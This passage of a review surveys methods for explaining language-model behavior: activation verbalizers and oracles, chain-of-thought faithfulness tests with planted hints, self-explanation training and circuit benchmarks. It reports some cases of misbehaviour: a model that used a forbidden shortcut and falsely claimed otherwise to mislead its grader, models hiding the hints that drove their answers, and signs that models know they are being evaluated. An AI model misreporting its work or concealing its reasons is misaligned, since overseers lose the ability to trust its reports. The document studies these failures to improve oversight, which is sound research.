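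*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a simple version of this objection on one publicly released system. The reconstructor stood in for a human monitor and compared candidate descriptions with the true activation, which a real monitor never sees. It ranked the activation's own description above one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. In a second test, the alternatives differed from the original by a single false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". The reconstructor ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, and with 35 conversations this could be chance (95% range 47% to 73%).

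Such false claims increased the reconstruction's angular error by only 0.06 degrees on average, while light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore far more sensitive to changes in wording than to whether the claims were true.

The test treats the verbalizer's original text as true, although such texts often contain errors. If the original claim was false, neither version should be preferred, which would pull the result towards 50%. The test also covers only facts about the conversation. Still, the score barely distinguishes true from false on facts that are easy to look up, so it is poor support for claims that no one can check.

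Bazzani and Mossing found a related problem in training. The descriptions improved at first but then became worse at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem, even though the reconstruction scores kept rising.

The natural reply is that the edits to the rhyme and the reward changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept that evidence but say it comes from the experiment, not the reconstruction score. They also note that the reward experiment does not show whether the activation holds a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since each would respond to the edit in the same way.

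They propose making such experiments routine. A program would edit the part of a description meant to explain the activation and check whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the claim counts as unverified. Otherwise, the program makes the corresponding change to the target's activation and checks whether the behavior changes as the claim implies. An operator would see which claims had passed. These checks require further runs of the target in addition to generating the description, so they would suit an audit better than a live conversation.

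Even this would not settle some of the most important claims. According to Anthropic, on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test, descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal states showed signs that it knew it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Making test questions more realistic tended to reduce these signs. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that represented only the format of a test would show the same pattern. Nobody can check which account is right by observing the model's belief directly.

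### Rebuilding the text and answering from it

More than half of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby tokens, so it may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* with pairs of problems. One version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area, so the target model lacked information it needed. They then picked neutral phrases that appeared in the target's reasoning on both versions, such as "That means we only need to".

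The words were identical but the target's situation differed, so an oracle that read the target's internal state should have given different answers. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing.

In another test, the researchers altered the target's earlier reasoning to give it a new reason to stop and reconsider. Whenever the oracle correctly named the new reason, it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it was reading. An AI judge also rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers vague or generic, and many contained too little detail to be wrong.

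Oracles sometimes detect more than the text shows. When the researchers pushed the target slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the target's writing. Bazzani and Mossing report similar evidence for natural language autoencoders. A small model predicted a writer's age or native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, under almost every wording of the question. But a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone. An operator with access to a stronger model might get the best results by giving it the conversation.

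### Better training and a two-stage method

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blame part of the problem on the training questions. They had another model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations from that part, so an oracle gains less by reconstructing the text. Together with other changes, such as reading several layers at once, this raised the score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, and a separate score for avoiding invented details from 68.8% to 84.6%.

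Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gains in ability marginal and report that the oracles still often make things up. Data that is better for one purpose can also be worse for another. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tried a new mix of training data for oracles.

The oracle in that 2026 paper became much better at detecting when a model games its scoring, but worse at detecting the other four behaviors tested, including flattery.

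Asking the same question repeatedly helps more with reliability. On the secret-word task, single answers from an oracle were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then took ten answers to each question and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accepted answers were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of the questions got one. For an operator, getting no answer may still be better than getting a confident guess.

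Bazzani and Mossing trained with an AI judge that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since vague statements are rarely wrong. Using it only in a short phase at the end made the claims more accurate without much loss elsewhere.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use two models in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. The first reconstructs the source text from an activation without seeing any question. The second answers questions from the reconstructed text alone. If an answer is wrong, a user can check whether the error was already in that text.

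To improve the first model, the researchers sampled eight reconstructions of each text and trained the model to prefer the better ones, judged by whether they preserved the overall meaning, the details, and the names and numbers. On activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score for questions about overall meaning rose to 0.625, 17.1 points above the best competing method. The score for details rose by up to 9.3 points, to 0.624. The comparison did not include natural language autoencoders.

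The texts had at most 64 tokens, and in the version that scored highest for meaning, more than a third of the reconstructions were highly repetitive. The method also shows only what an activation retains of the input, which the operator can normally read anyway. Operators usually want to know what the model did with the input, and the method doesn't show that.

### Whether a description predicts behavior

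An operator who asks why a model gave an answer often wants to know what would have changed it. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a description of the model's activations could reveal this, using multiple-choice questions in which a small mark pointed to a wrong option. They kept cases where the model answered wrongly and checked whether it would have done so without the mark. An AI judge read a description of the model's activation at the mark and estimated whether the mark had caused the error. Performance improved early in training, but further training had no effect, nor did any of their changes to the method.

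They also cite an experiment on predicting whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than a method given only the conversation. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better verbalizers won't help, and the operator has to change the prompt and run the model again to find out.

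### Who uses these tools

Most users of these tools so far are researchers who study or audit models. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, Mythos Preview had used a forbidden shortcut in a task and added a line saying it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model meant this line to mislead the grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also used the method while training Claude Opus 4.8.

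Anthropic has released its code and trained systems for several open models, and anyone can try them on the Neuronpedia website. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark applied the method to the differences between an original model and an altered one, and recovered the secret word for most of the altered models. According to *Building better activation oracles*, Bauer and colleagues offered the public a live version of their oracles for a week.

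None of these studies measured whether ordinary operators make better decisions with such a tool. An AI agent carried out the audit, AI judges scored most of the descriptions, and Denamganaï used the reconstructor in place of a human monitor. The people who read descriptions closely were mostly the researchers, who knew to look for themes and distrust details. A doctor or loan officer might take a precise, well-written detail as a sign of accuracy, although precise details are the most likely to be false. In the loan experiment, people who talked with the fluent agent relied too much on the model's advice, even though the agent's replies were based on explanations from established methods, not from a verbalizer whose output includes fabricated claims.

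## Asking a language model to explain itself

Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer just ask it. They don't need a second model or an analyst, and they can ask follow-up questions. At 50 tokens a second, a 100-token explanation takes two seconds, which meets Robert Miller's limit for conversation. But the model generates the explanation like any other text, and no step checks whether it describes what produced the answer.

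A language model can give reasons before or after its answer. Reasoning models write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token depends on the text so far, so these steps can influence the answer, though they may have as little effect as the written reasons of some driving models. An explanation that the user requests afterwards cannot have influenced the answer. The model generates it from the question, the answer and the request for reasons, and it may describe a sensible way to reach the answer that the model did not use.

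Researchers can test a chain of thought by cutting it short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect varied substantially from task to task. Explanations written after the answer need a different test, because altering them cannot change the answer.

### Planting a hint

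Suppose a model picks B on a multiple-choice question but picks C when the prompt includes a hint that the answer is C. The hint probably changed the answer, so the model's explanation should mention it if the explanation is faithful.

Young ran this test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions. The written hints always pointed to a wrong option, and models switched to that option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

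Young also scored the same chains of thought with a keyword search, which passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
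| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, the chains of thought look almost entirely faithful by keyword search but only about half faithful by Claude's judgment. The keyword search accepts any mention of the hint, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model writes that a professor favors C but that it will work the problem out anyway, and then answers C, it passes the keyword search but may fail Claude's check. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other, although Young considers the ranking of the models stable across the two. Young did not check either method against human labels.

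The results also depend on the details of the test. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose hints Young adapted, reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, or the model had changed. Young also cites Chen and colleagues' more worrying finding that when training led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

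Many users read only the final answer. Keyword matching alone found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Young did not ask any model to explain itself afterwards, so the figures don't show how the models would have replied to a user who asked.

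*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might make the model look for an argument in favor of C, and that argument might then produce the answer. The written steps would be real but would omit the reason the model took them. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists other possibilities, such as a slight bias that builds up over many steps, and distinguishes between them by rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning. Even if the written steps were accurate, a user would still want to know that a professor's opinion had changed the answer.

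### Predicting the next answer

The hint test covers only causes that researchers plant, and it becomes less informative as hints stop changing models' answers. A more general test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines counterfactual simulation as a task in which an observer sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input.

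For example, suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age. Age must have mattered, so a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should have made the second easier to predict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this as

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

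If an observer predicts 70% of the answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. In most pairs, the second case was a real record that differed from the first in one or two features. Five other language models made the predictions, and explanations from all 18 models improved their accuracy. The normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The average normalized gain across models was 43% for diabetes cases but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

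Some answers are unpredictable because the model does not always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor given the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of only 78%. The model's explanations achieved a gain of 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the altered case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, although its explanation implied that it would go straight again.

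Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These substitutes produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own explanations. The researchers take the difference of two to four points as evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that other models' explanations lack. But the substitutes produced about nine-tenths of the gain without that information, either because different models reach answers in similar ways or because any sensible account of an answer helps. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has reported its own reasons.

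### When people make the predictions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and GPT-4's answer. They predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car, first without an explanation and then with one.

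Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, an increase that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An operator in the same position would become much more confident about what the model will do but hardly any better at predicting it.

The participants' comments suggest that people did well when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, such as that a lunch program covers eligible students, and worse when they focused on a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, one person reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

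The same kinds of explanation helped language models far more, raising a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. The model's predictions matched people's on only about 60% of the questions both answered, and guessing on yes-or-no questions would often produce a match too. The favorable results from Mayne and colleagues may therefore not carry over to people, because all their predictors were language models.

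Hong and Roth also compared reasoning written before the answer with explanations written afterwards. For the weaker model, the average gain was 30.2 points with the earlier reasoning and 31.5 with the later explanations. For the stronger model, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6. Mayne and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion whether they used chains of thought or explanations written for users. A chain of thought can influence the answer, but in these tests it did not help observers predict the model's next answer any better than the other explanations did.

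### Training models to describe themselves

If models explain themselves poorly because nobody has trained them to do it well, training might help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint at the end and asked it to predict whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. They determined the correct response by removing the hint and running the model again.

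Before training, Qwen got both parts right 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although about half of the answers did change. After training, it got both parts right 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task with Qwen as its subject, reached 58.1%. Qwen was also better than Llama at predicting the effect of replacing one of Qwen's activations (64.0% against 54.1%). Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, meaning information that an outside observer lacks.

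However, training changes a model, and the trained Qwen in this experiment described the original Qwen, so its descriptions might not fit its own behavior. Li and colleagues also warn that in high-stakes uses, people must always check such descriptions with more rigorous methods.

Another risk is that a model learns to guess its internal state from the text instead of reading that state directly. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses this by changing the model's internal signals during training, so that they can't be predicted from the text alone. The model's reports improved, particularly on data unlike its training data, but the skill did not extend to neurons or layers absent from training.

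A single planted hint is also much simpler than the causes of ordinary behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions. They therefore built CHIVE, a system that looks for strange behavior in real conversations. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects many new responses to each version and measures how often the behavior recurs.

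In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names apparently led it to treat the numbers as limits instead of working through the arithmetic.

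Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behavior. Both improved considerably, including on planted hints and on conversations from a source absent from their training. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations.

Most users, though, ask open questions, such as why the model got the range wrong. Training models to write full explanations had mixed results. The larger model's accuracy at recognizing when a hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's did not improve. On other behaviors, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

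Karvonen and colleagues also found no evidence of privileged access. When they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' result, perhaps because the tasks differed. If Karvonen and colleagues' finding holds for everyday behavior, a user gains nothing by asking the model that gave the answer rather than another, and might do better to show the conversation to a stronger model.

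A user who suspects a particular cause can also do better by changing the prompt and running it again. If the user renamed the parameters, the mistake would almost certainly disappear on the first try. Smaller effects take many repetitions to detect. A complete CHIVE investigation needs 150 to 450 responses, at 30 per edit, and costs one or two dollars. That is reasonable for an audit but too slow for a quick question during a chat.

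### A model that teaches its user

In June 2025, Kim, Hewitt and three colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more ambitious kind of conversation in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. The model would teach the user how it works. It would take the initiative, for example by clarifying a point before the user asks. It would explain over many turns and keep track of what the user knows, wants and misunderstands, while the user gradually learned how the model behaves.

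Mathur and Desai describe a scenario in which an AI tutor has no such record. A student gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times, and the tutor gives her the same correct explanation each time. She keeps misreading which term to isolate first, but the tutor never asks what she thinks went wrong. Kim and colleagues want a model to notice this kind of confusion and change its approach.

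Their examples are also hypothetical. In one, a model trained on the full history of a software project talks to its developers, suggests hypotheses and points out patterns they have overlooked. In another, a chess program learns through conversation that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then designs puzzles to teach the player a strategy that humans have not discovered. This example builds on work by Schut and colleagues, who taught grandmasters concepts from the chess program AlphaZero.

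In a third example, researchers switch off or amplify parts of a model while it explains what has changed, much as surgeons talk to a patient during awake brain surgery. This method has the best safeguard against unfaithful explanations, because researchers can compare what the model writes with the effects of their interventions. But it requires access to the model's internals, which most users don't have.

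A good teacher has to understand the subject, and Kim and colleagues concede that models have little understanding of why they sometimes perform well and sometimes don't. They hope the user and the model can work this out together by discussing hypothetical cases that the user poses. But if the model only describes what it would do, the user is relying on another self-report and would learn more by giving it the actual case and seeing what it does.

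Kim and colleagues also concede that a conversation may miss important behaviors, because it trades completeness for interaction. They consider the approach unsuitable if a model successfully deceives its user. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend methods that inspect the model directly. However, they suggest that a long, probing dialogue would make it harder for the model to keep a deception consistent, especially if researchers manipulated its internals during the conversation.

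The proposal does not include a user study. The experiments described earlier tested parts of the idea, with mixed results. The Explanation Navigator's guided chat helped people read explanations correctly, but people in the loan experiment who talked freely with an agent gave up more of their correct answers. Neither system kept the detailed record of the user's knowledge that Kim and colleagues propose.

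### When every conversation is different

Testing the full proposal would be difficult because the user's replies are part of the method. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Unlike a heatmap, which looks the same to everyone, a conversation changes with each question, and small differences in wording can change the model's replies. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that the interpretation depends on the path the conversation happened to take. This makes results hard to reproduce and causes hard to isolate.

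Suppose two auditors ask a model why it flagged the same payment. One begins by asking about the amount and the other about the country, and each gets a coherent explanation built around that factor. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that others can check. Comparing the summaries would reveal the disagreement, but someone would have to change the amount and the country separately and rerun the model to test which explanation was right.

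Researchers could still measure the average benefit by randomly assigning people to a conversation or a fixed explanation, then asking everyone to predict the model's behavior on the same new cases. Kim and colleagues propose prediction as one measure of understanding, along with practical results such as a chess player's rating. Even if conversations helped on average, any particular one could be inaccurate, so an operator would need to check the claims that mattered.

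Because tests with people are expensive, Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models in place of users during development. But in Hong and Roth's study, explanations helped language models far more than human participants, so a teaching method that works well on simulated users may do little for real ones.

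## Benchmarks for the quality of explanations

To test an image classifier, researchers compare its labels with labels that people gave the same pictures. They cannot test explanations this way, because nobody knows the true explanation of a large network's output in a form short enough to compare. Shapley values come closest, but even they are correct only for the chosen way of removing features.

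Researchers have no correct explanation to check against, so they use three substitutes. They compute automatic scores, which measure how the output changes when a program alters the parts that an explanation ranks highest. They also build models with a known mechanism to see whether a method finds it, and they test what people can do with an explanation. A benchmark fixes such tests in advance so that researchers can compare methods under the same conditions, though a method that beats others on one test often loses to them on another.

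### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined two scores for heatmaps of pictures. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the picture, starting with the ones the heatmap ranks highest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the heatmap is good, the probability falls quickly, so a lower score is better. For the insertion score, the program starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. The probability should then rise quickly, so a higher score is better. *FastSHAP* used versions of both scores in its tests on photographs.

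Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to score heatmaps without human input. A common alternative was to check whether a heatmap highlights the object that a person had outlined, such as a car. But a classifier may recognize cars partly by the road beneath them. A heatmap that highlights the road would then be faithful to the classifier but would be marked wrong for not matching the outline.

The two scores can conflict even for a tiny model. Suppose a model outputs 0.8 if its input contains both A and B. Otherwise, it outputs 0.6 if the input contains C and 0 if it doesn't. The input here contains all three. The table lists the output after each step, and each score is the sum of those outputs.

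| Ranking | Outputs as features are added | Insertion (higher is better) | Outputs as features are removed | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 1.2 |
| A, C, B | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6 |
| C, A, B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8 |

Of the first two rankings, A, B, C scores better on insertion and A, C, B scores better on deletion. Someone who knew the model's rule would name A and B, because the model ignores C whenever both are present. Yet ranking A and B first gives the worst possible deletion score. The best insertion score goes to a ranking with C first, although removing C from the full input doesn't change the output. The exact Shapley values also put C first, at 0.4 against 0.2 each for A and B. This happens because C is a backup that the model uses when A or B is missing.

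The same conflict appears with real classifiers. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the RISE method had the best insertion score on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. It scored 0.50, against 0.28 for DeepLIFT, a method that traces the output back through the network. On deletion, where lower is better, DeepLIFT scored 0.014 and RISE 0.044. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives one reason for this conflict. Sharp heatmaps tend to do well on deletion, while spread-out ones tend to do well on insertion because they bring in more secondary information.

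Software toolkits such as Quantus and OpenXAI make it easy to compute many automatic scores, but someone still has to decide which one matters when the scores conflict.

### Altered pictures, retraining and randomization

Removing pixels also creates pictures unlike any the model saw in training. If the output drops, the pixels may have mattered, or the model may handle pictures with missing parts badly. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that adding an oval patch to a plain background can make a classifier see a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred picture, which has fewer sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real picture, while insertion starts far from it.

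One remedy is to retrain the model. *Directions in Interpretability* (Fong, 2023) lists a version by Hooker and colleagues, in which researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from the training pictures, train a new model on what is left and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new model has learned from pictures with holes, the holes no longer disrupt its predictions. But it is not the model that needed explaining. In the example with three features, a new model trained without A could learn to rely on C alone. Its accuracy might hardly fall, and A would look unimportant although the original model used it. Retraining also requires a full training run for each combination of explanation method and share of pixels removed.

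In a randomization check, which is quicker, researchers replace the model's learned parameters with random numbers and compute the heatmap again. If the heatmap looks much the same, it cannot have depended on what the model learned, and may only trace the edges in the picture. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) point out in *HIVE* that several heatmap methods fail basic checks of this general kind. Passing is a very low standard, since a heatmap could depend on the parameters and still highlight the wrong pixels.

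### When methods disagree

Two explanation methods often rank the features of the same prediction differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem and studied it across six methods, four datasets and eight models. Of the practitioners they interviewed, 84% had encountered it in their daily work, and none of their ways of handling it followed a clear principle. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5.

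Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to a patient's estimated risk for every year of age, and the patient is 60. Age correctly gets a score of 0.40 when the baseline is a patient aged 20, and a score of 0 when the baseline is a patient aged 60. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulated data to study such effects and notes that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline.

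When two methods give different explanations, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both explain the same output, divide the input into the same features, use the same baseline and remove features in the same way. The difference points to a fault in a method only if all of these match. This is sound advice for researchers, but an operator looking at two heatmaps usually cannot find out which baselines produced them.

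Another response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. This could spare users some confusion, but it does not by itself make the explanations more faithful. Two methods can agree on a wrong ranking of features, and their agreement is weaker evidence when the model was trained to produce it.

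### Building a model with a known mechanism

If researchers design a model's mechanism themselves, they can check explanations against it. For ordinary language models, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) identifies no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit, meaning the set of parts and connections that carries out a task. InterpBench avoids this problem with a collection of partly artificial models, built in three steps. A person writes a short program from operations that a language model's architecture can perform. A compiler turns the program into the parameters of a network. A training procedure then produces a second network that keeps the same mechanism but whose parameters look more like those of an ordinary model. This procedure is not reliable. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied it to 30 candidate models, only 8 passed the check on the result.

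*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests methods on a model of this kind and on four ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters. In the first of its two tracks, methods have to find circuits for tasks such as two-digit arithmetic, school science questions and completing "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name.

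A method ranks a model's parts or connections. A program keeps a small share of them, from 0.1% upwards, and replaces the activations of everything else with activations from a different prompt, such as one with other names. It then computes

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

m measures how strongly the model favours the right answer over the answer to the other prompt, and "empty" means the program has replaced everything. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, then f = 6/8 = 0.75. An f of 1 means the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does.

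MIB computes two scores from these values. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f across all circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding parts that help the model with a task, and CMD for explaining all of the model's behavior on the task, including unwanted behavior.

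For the model with the built-in mechanism, Mueller and colleagues could check whether a method scored the true connections above the others. The best method did so 81% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores. Activation patching, which replaces one connection at a time and measures the exact effect, reached only 28%. Yet it had the best CMD on the names task in GPT-2, a small and much-studied language model, so a good CMD on an ordinary model did not carry over to the one model whose true connections were known. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given activation patching too few examples because it is so slow, and that effects measured one at a time may not add up.

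The second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular quantity. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, because 7 and 5 make 12. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If a method has found where the model represents the carry, copying that part of the activation from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best method got the expected answer 65% of the time at the best layer. Features from sparse autoencoders reached 55% and plain neurons 58%, so the autoencoders again did not beat the simpler alternative.

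### How the choice of score picks the winner

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first public competition on MIB drew only three teams in the circuit track and one in the other. The most successful approach combined existing methods. Averaging the scores of four methods raised CPR on the names task in GPT-2 to 2.43, compared with 2.30 for the best single method.

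A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. Higher values mean the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, usually because it leaves out parts that work against that answer. In September 2026, MAttr, the method introduced in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), took first place on MIB's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a single ranking by training on circuits of all sizes at once.

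Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. First, very high values of f at some sizes can make up for low values at others. If f is 0 over half the range of sizes and 2 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, while CMD is also 1, which is very poor. Second, large circuits dominate CPR. A random ranking gets about 0.25 from the range between half the model and all of it alone, because f has to rise to 1 there anyway. Arora and colleagues added a score that gives small circuits more weight and measures how often the circuit gives the right answer, and MAttr did well on that too.

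A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared MAttr's published circuits with those from its own method, JuntaLearner. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot. On 1 − CMD, summed over 12 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 and MAttr scored 1.0. When the researchers capped f at 1 and gave small circuits more weight, MAttr again scored higher.

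They also disabled the circuit, left the rest of the model intact, and measured the effect. JuntaLearner did better on this test and caused less damage to other tasks. Each method did best on the kind of test it had trained for, since JuntaLearner trains by disabling the circuit and MAttr trains by disabling everything else. Which method gives the better explanation depends on whether a user wants to know which parts of the model are enough to produce an answer or which parts it would fail without.

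The two questions have different answers because language models contain backups, like C in the small example. In GPT-2, some attention heads copy the right name into the answer, and others take over if those fail. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested each group separately, the backups seemed far more important than the main heads (0.74 against 0.14). When they also held later parts of the model fixed, so that nothing could compensate, the main heads scored higher (1.16 against 0.60).

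### Circuits that miss the model's errors

An operator often wants an explanation because an answer looks wrong, but MIB provides little evidence about such cases. Its second track excludes every example that the model gets wrong, and CPR gives higher scores to circuits that favour the right answer.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. On the names task in GPT-2, four circuits from different methods matched the model's answer on 97% to 99% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. There were two possible answers, so random guessing would have matched about half of the errors. The circuits did worse because they nearly always gave the right name. One circuit, which researchers had worked out by hand, had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15% of the errors.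 Averages hide this because errors are rare; the model made only 225 in one set of 26,000 prompts.

Zhang and colleagues recovered missing parts of the hand-made circuit by searching for attention heads it had left out and restoring some of them at particular positions in the prompt. On new prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on right answers fell by less than half a percentage point.

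On some of MIB's science questions, a small circuit for Llama matched 80% of the model's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones. The gap arose because models tend to make errors when two options are nearly tied, and small changes can then easily change the answer. When the model was right but the options were equally close, the circuit matched only 47% of its answers. The circuit was therefore poor at close decisions in general, which would still matter to someone asking about a doubtful answer.

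### HIVE and the test of telling right from wrong

No automatic score measures whether a person can use an explanation to catch an error. Kim, Meister and colleagues designed HIVE to test this for image classifiers, and used it to evaluate four explanation methods with nearly 1,000 participants. Two produce heatmaps, and the other two compare parts of a picture with typical examples from the training data, such as the wing of a known bird.

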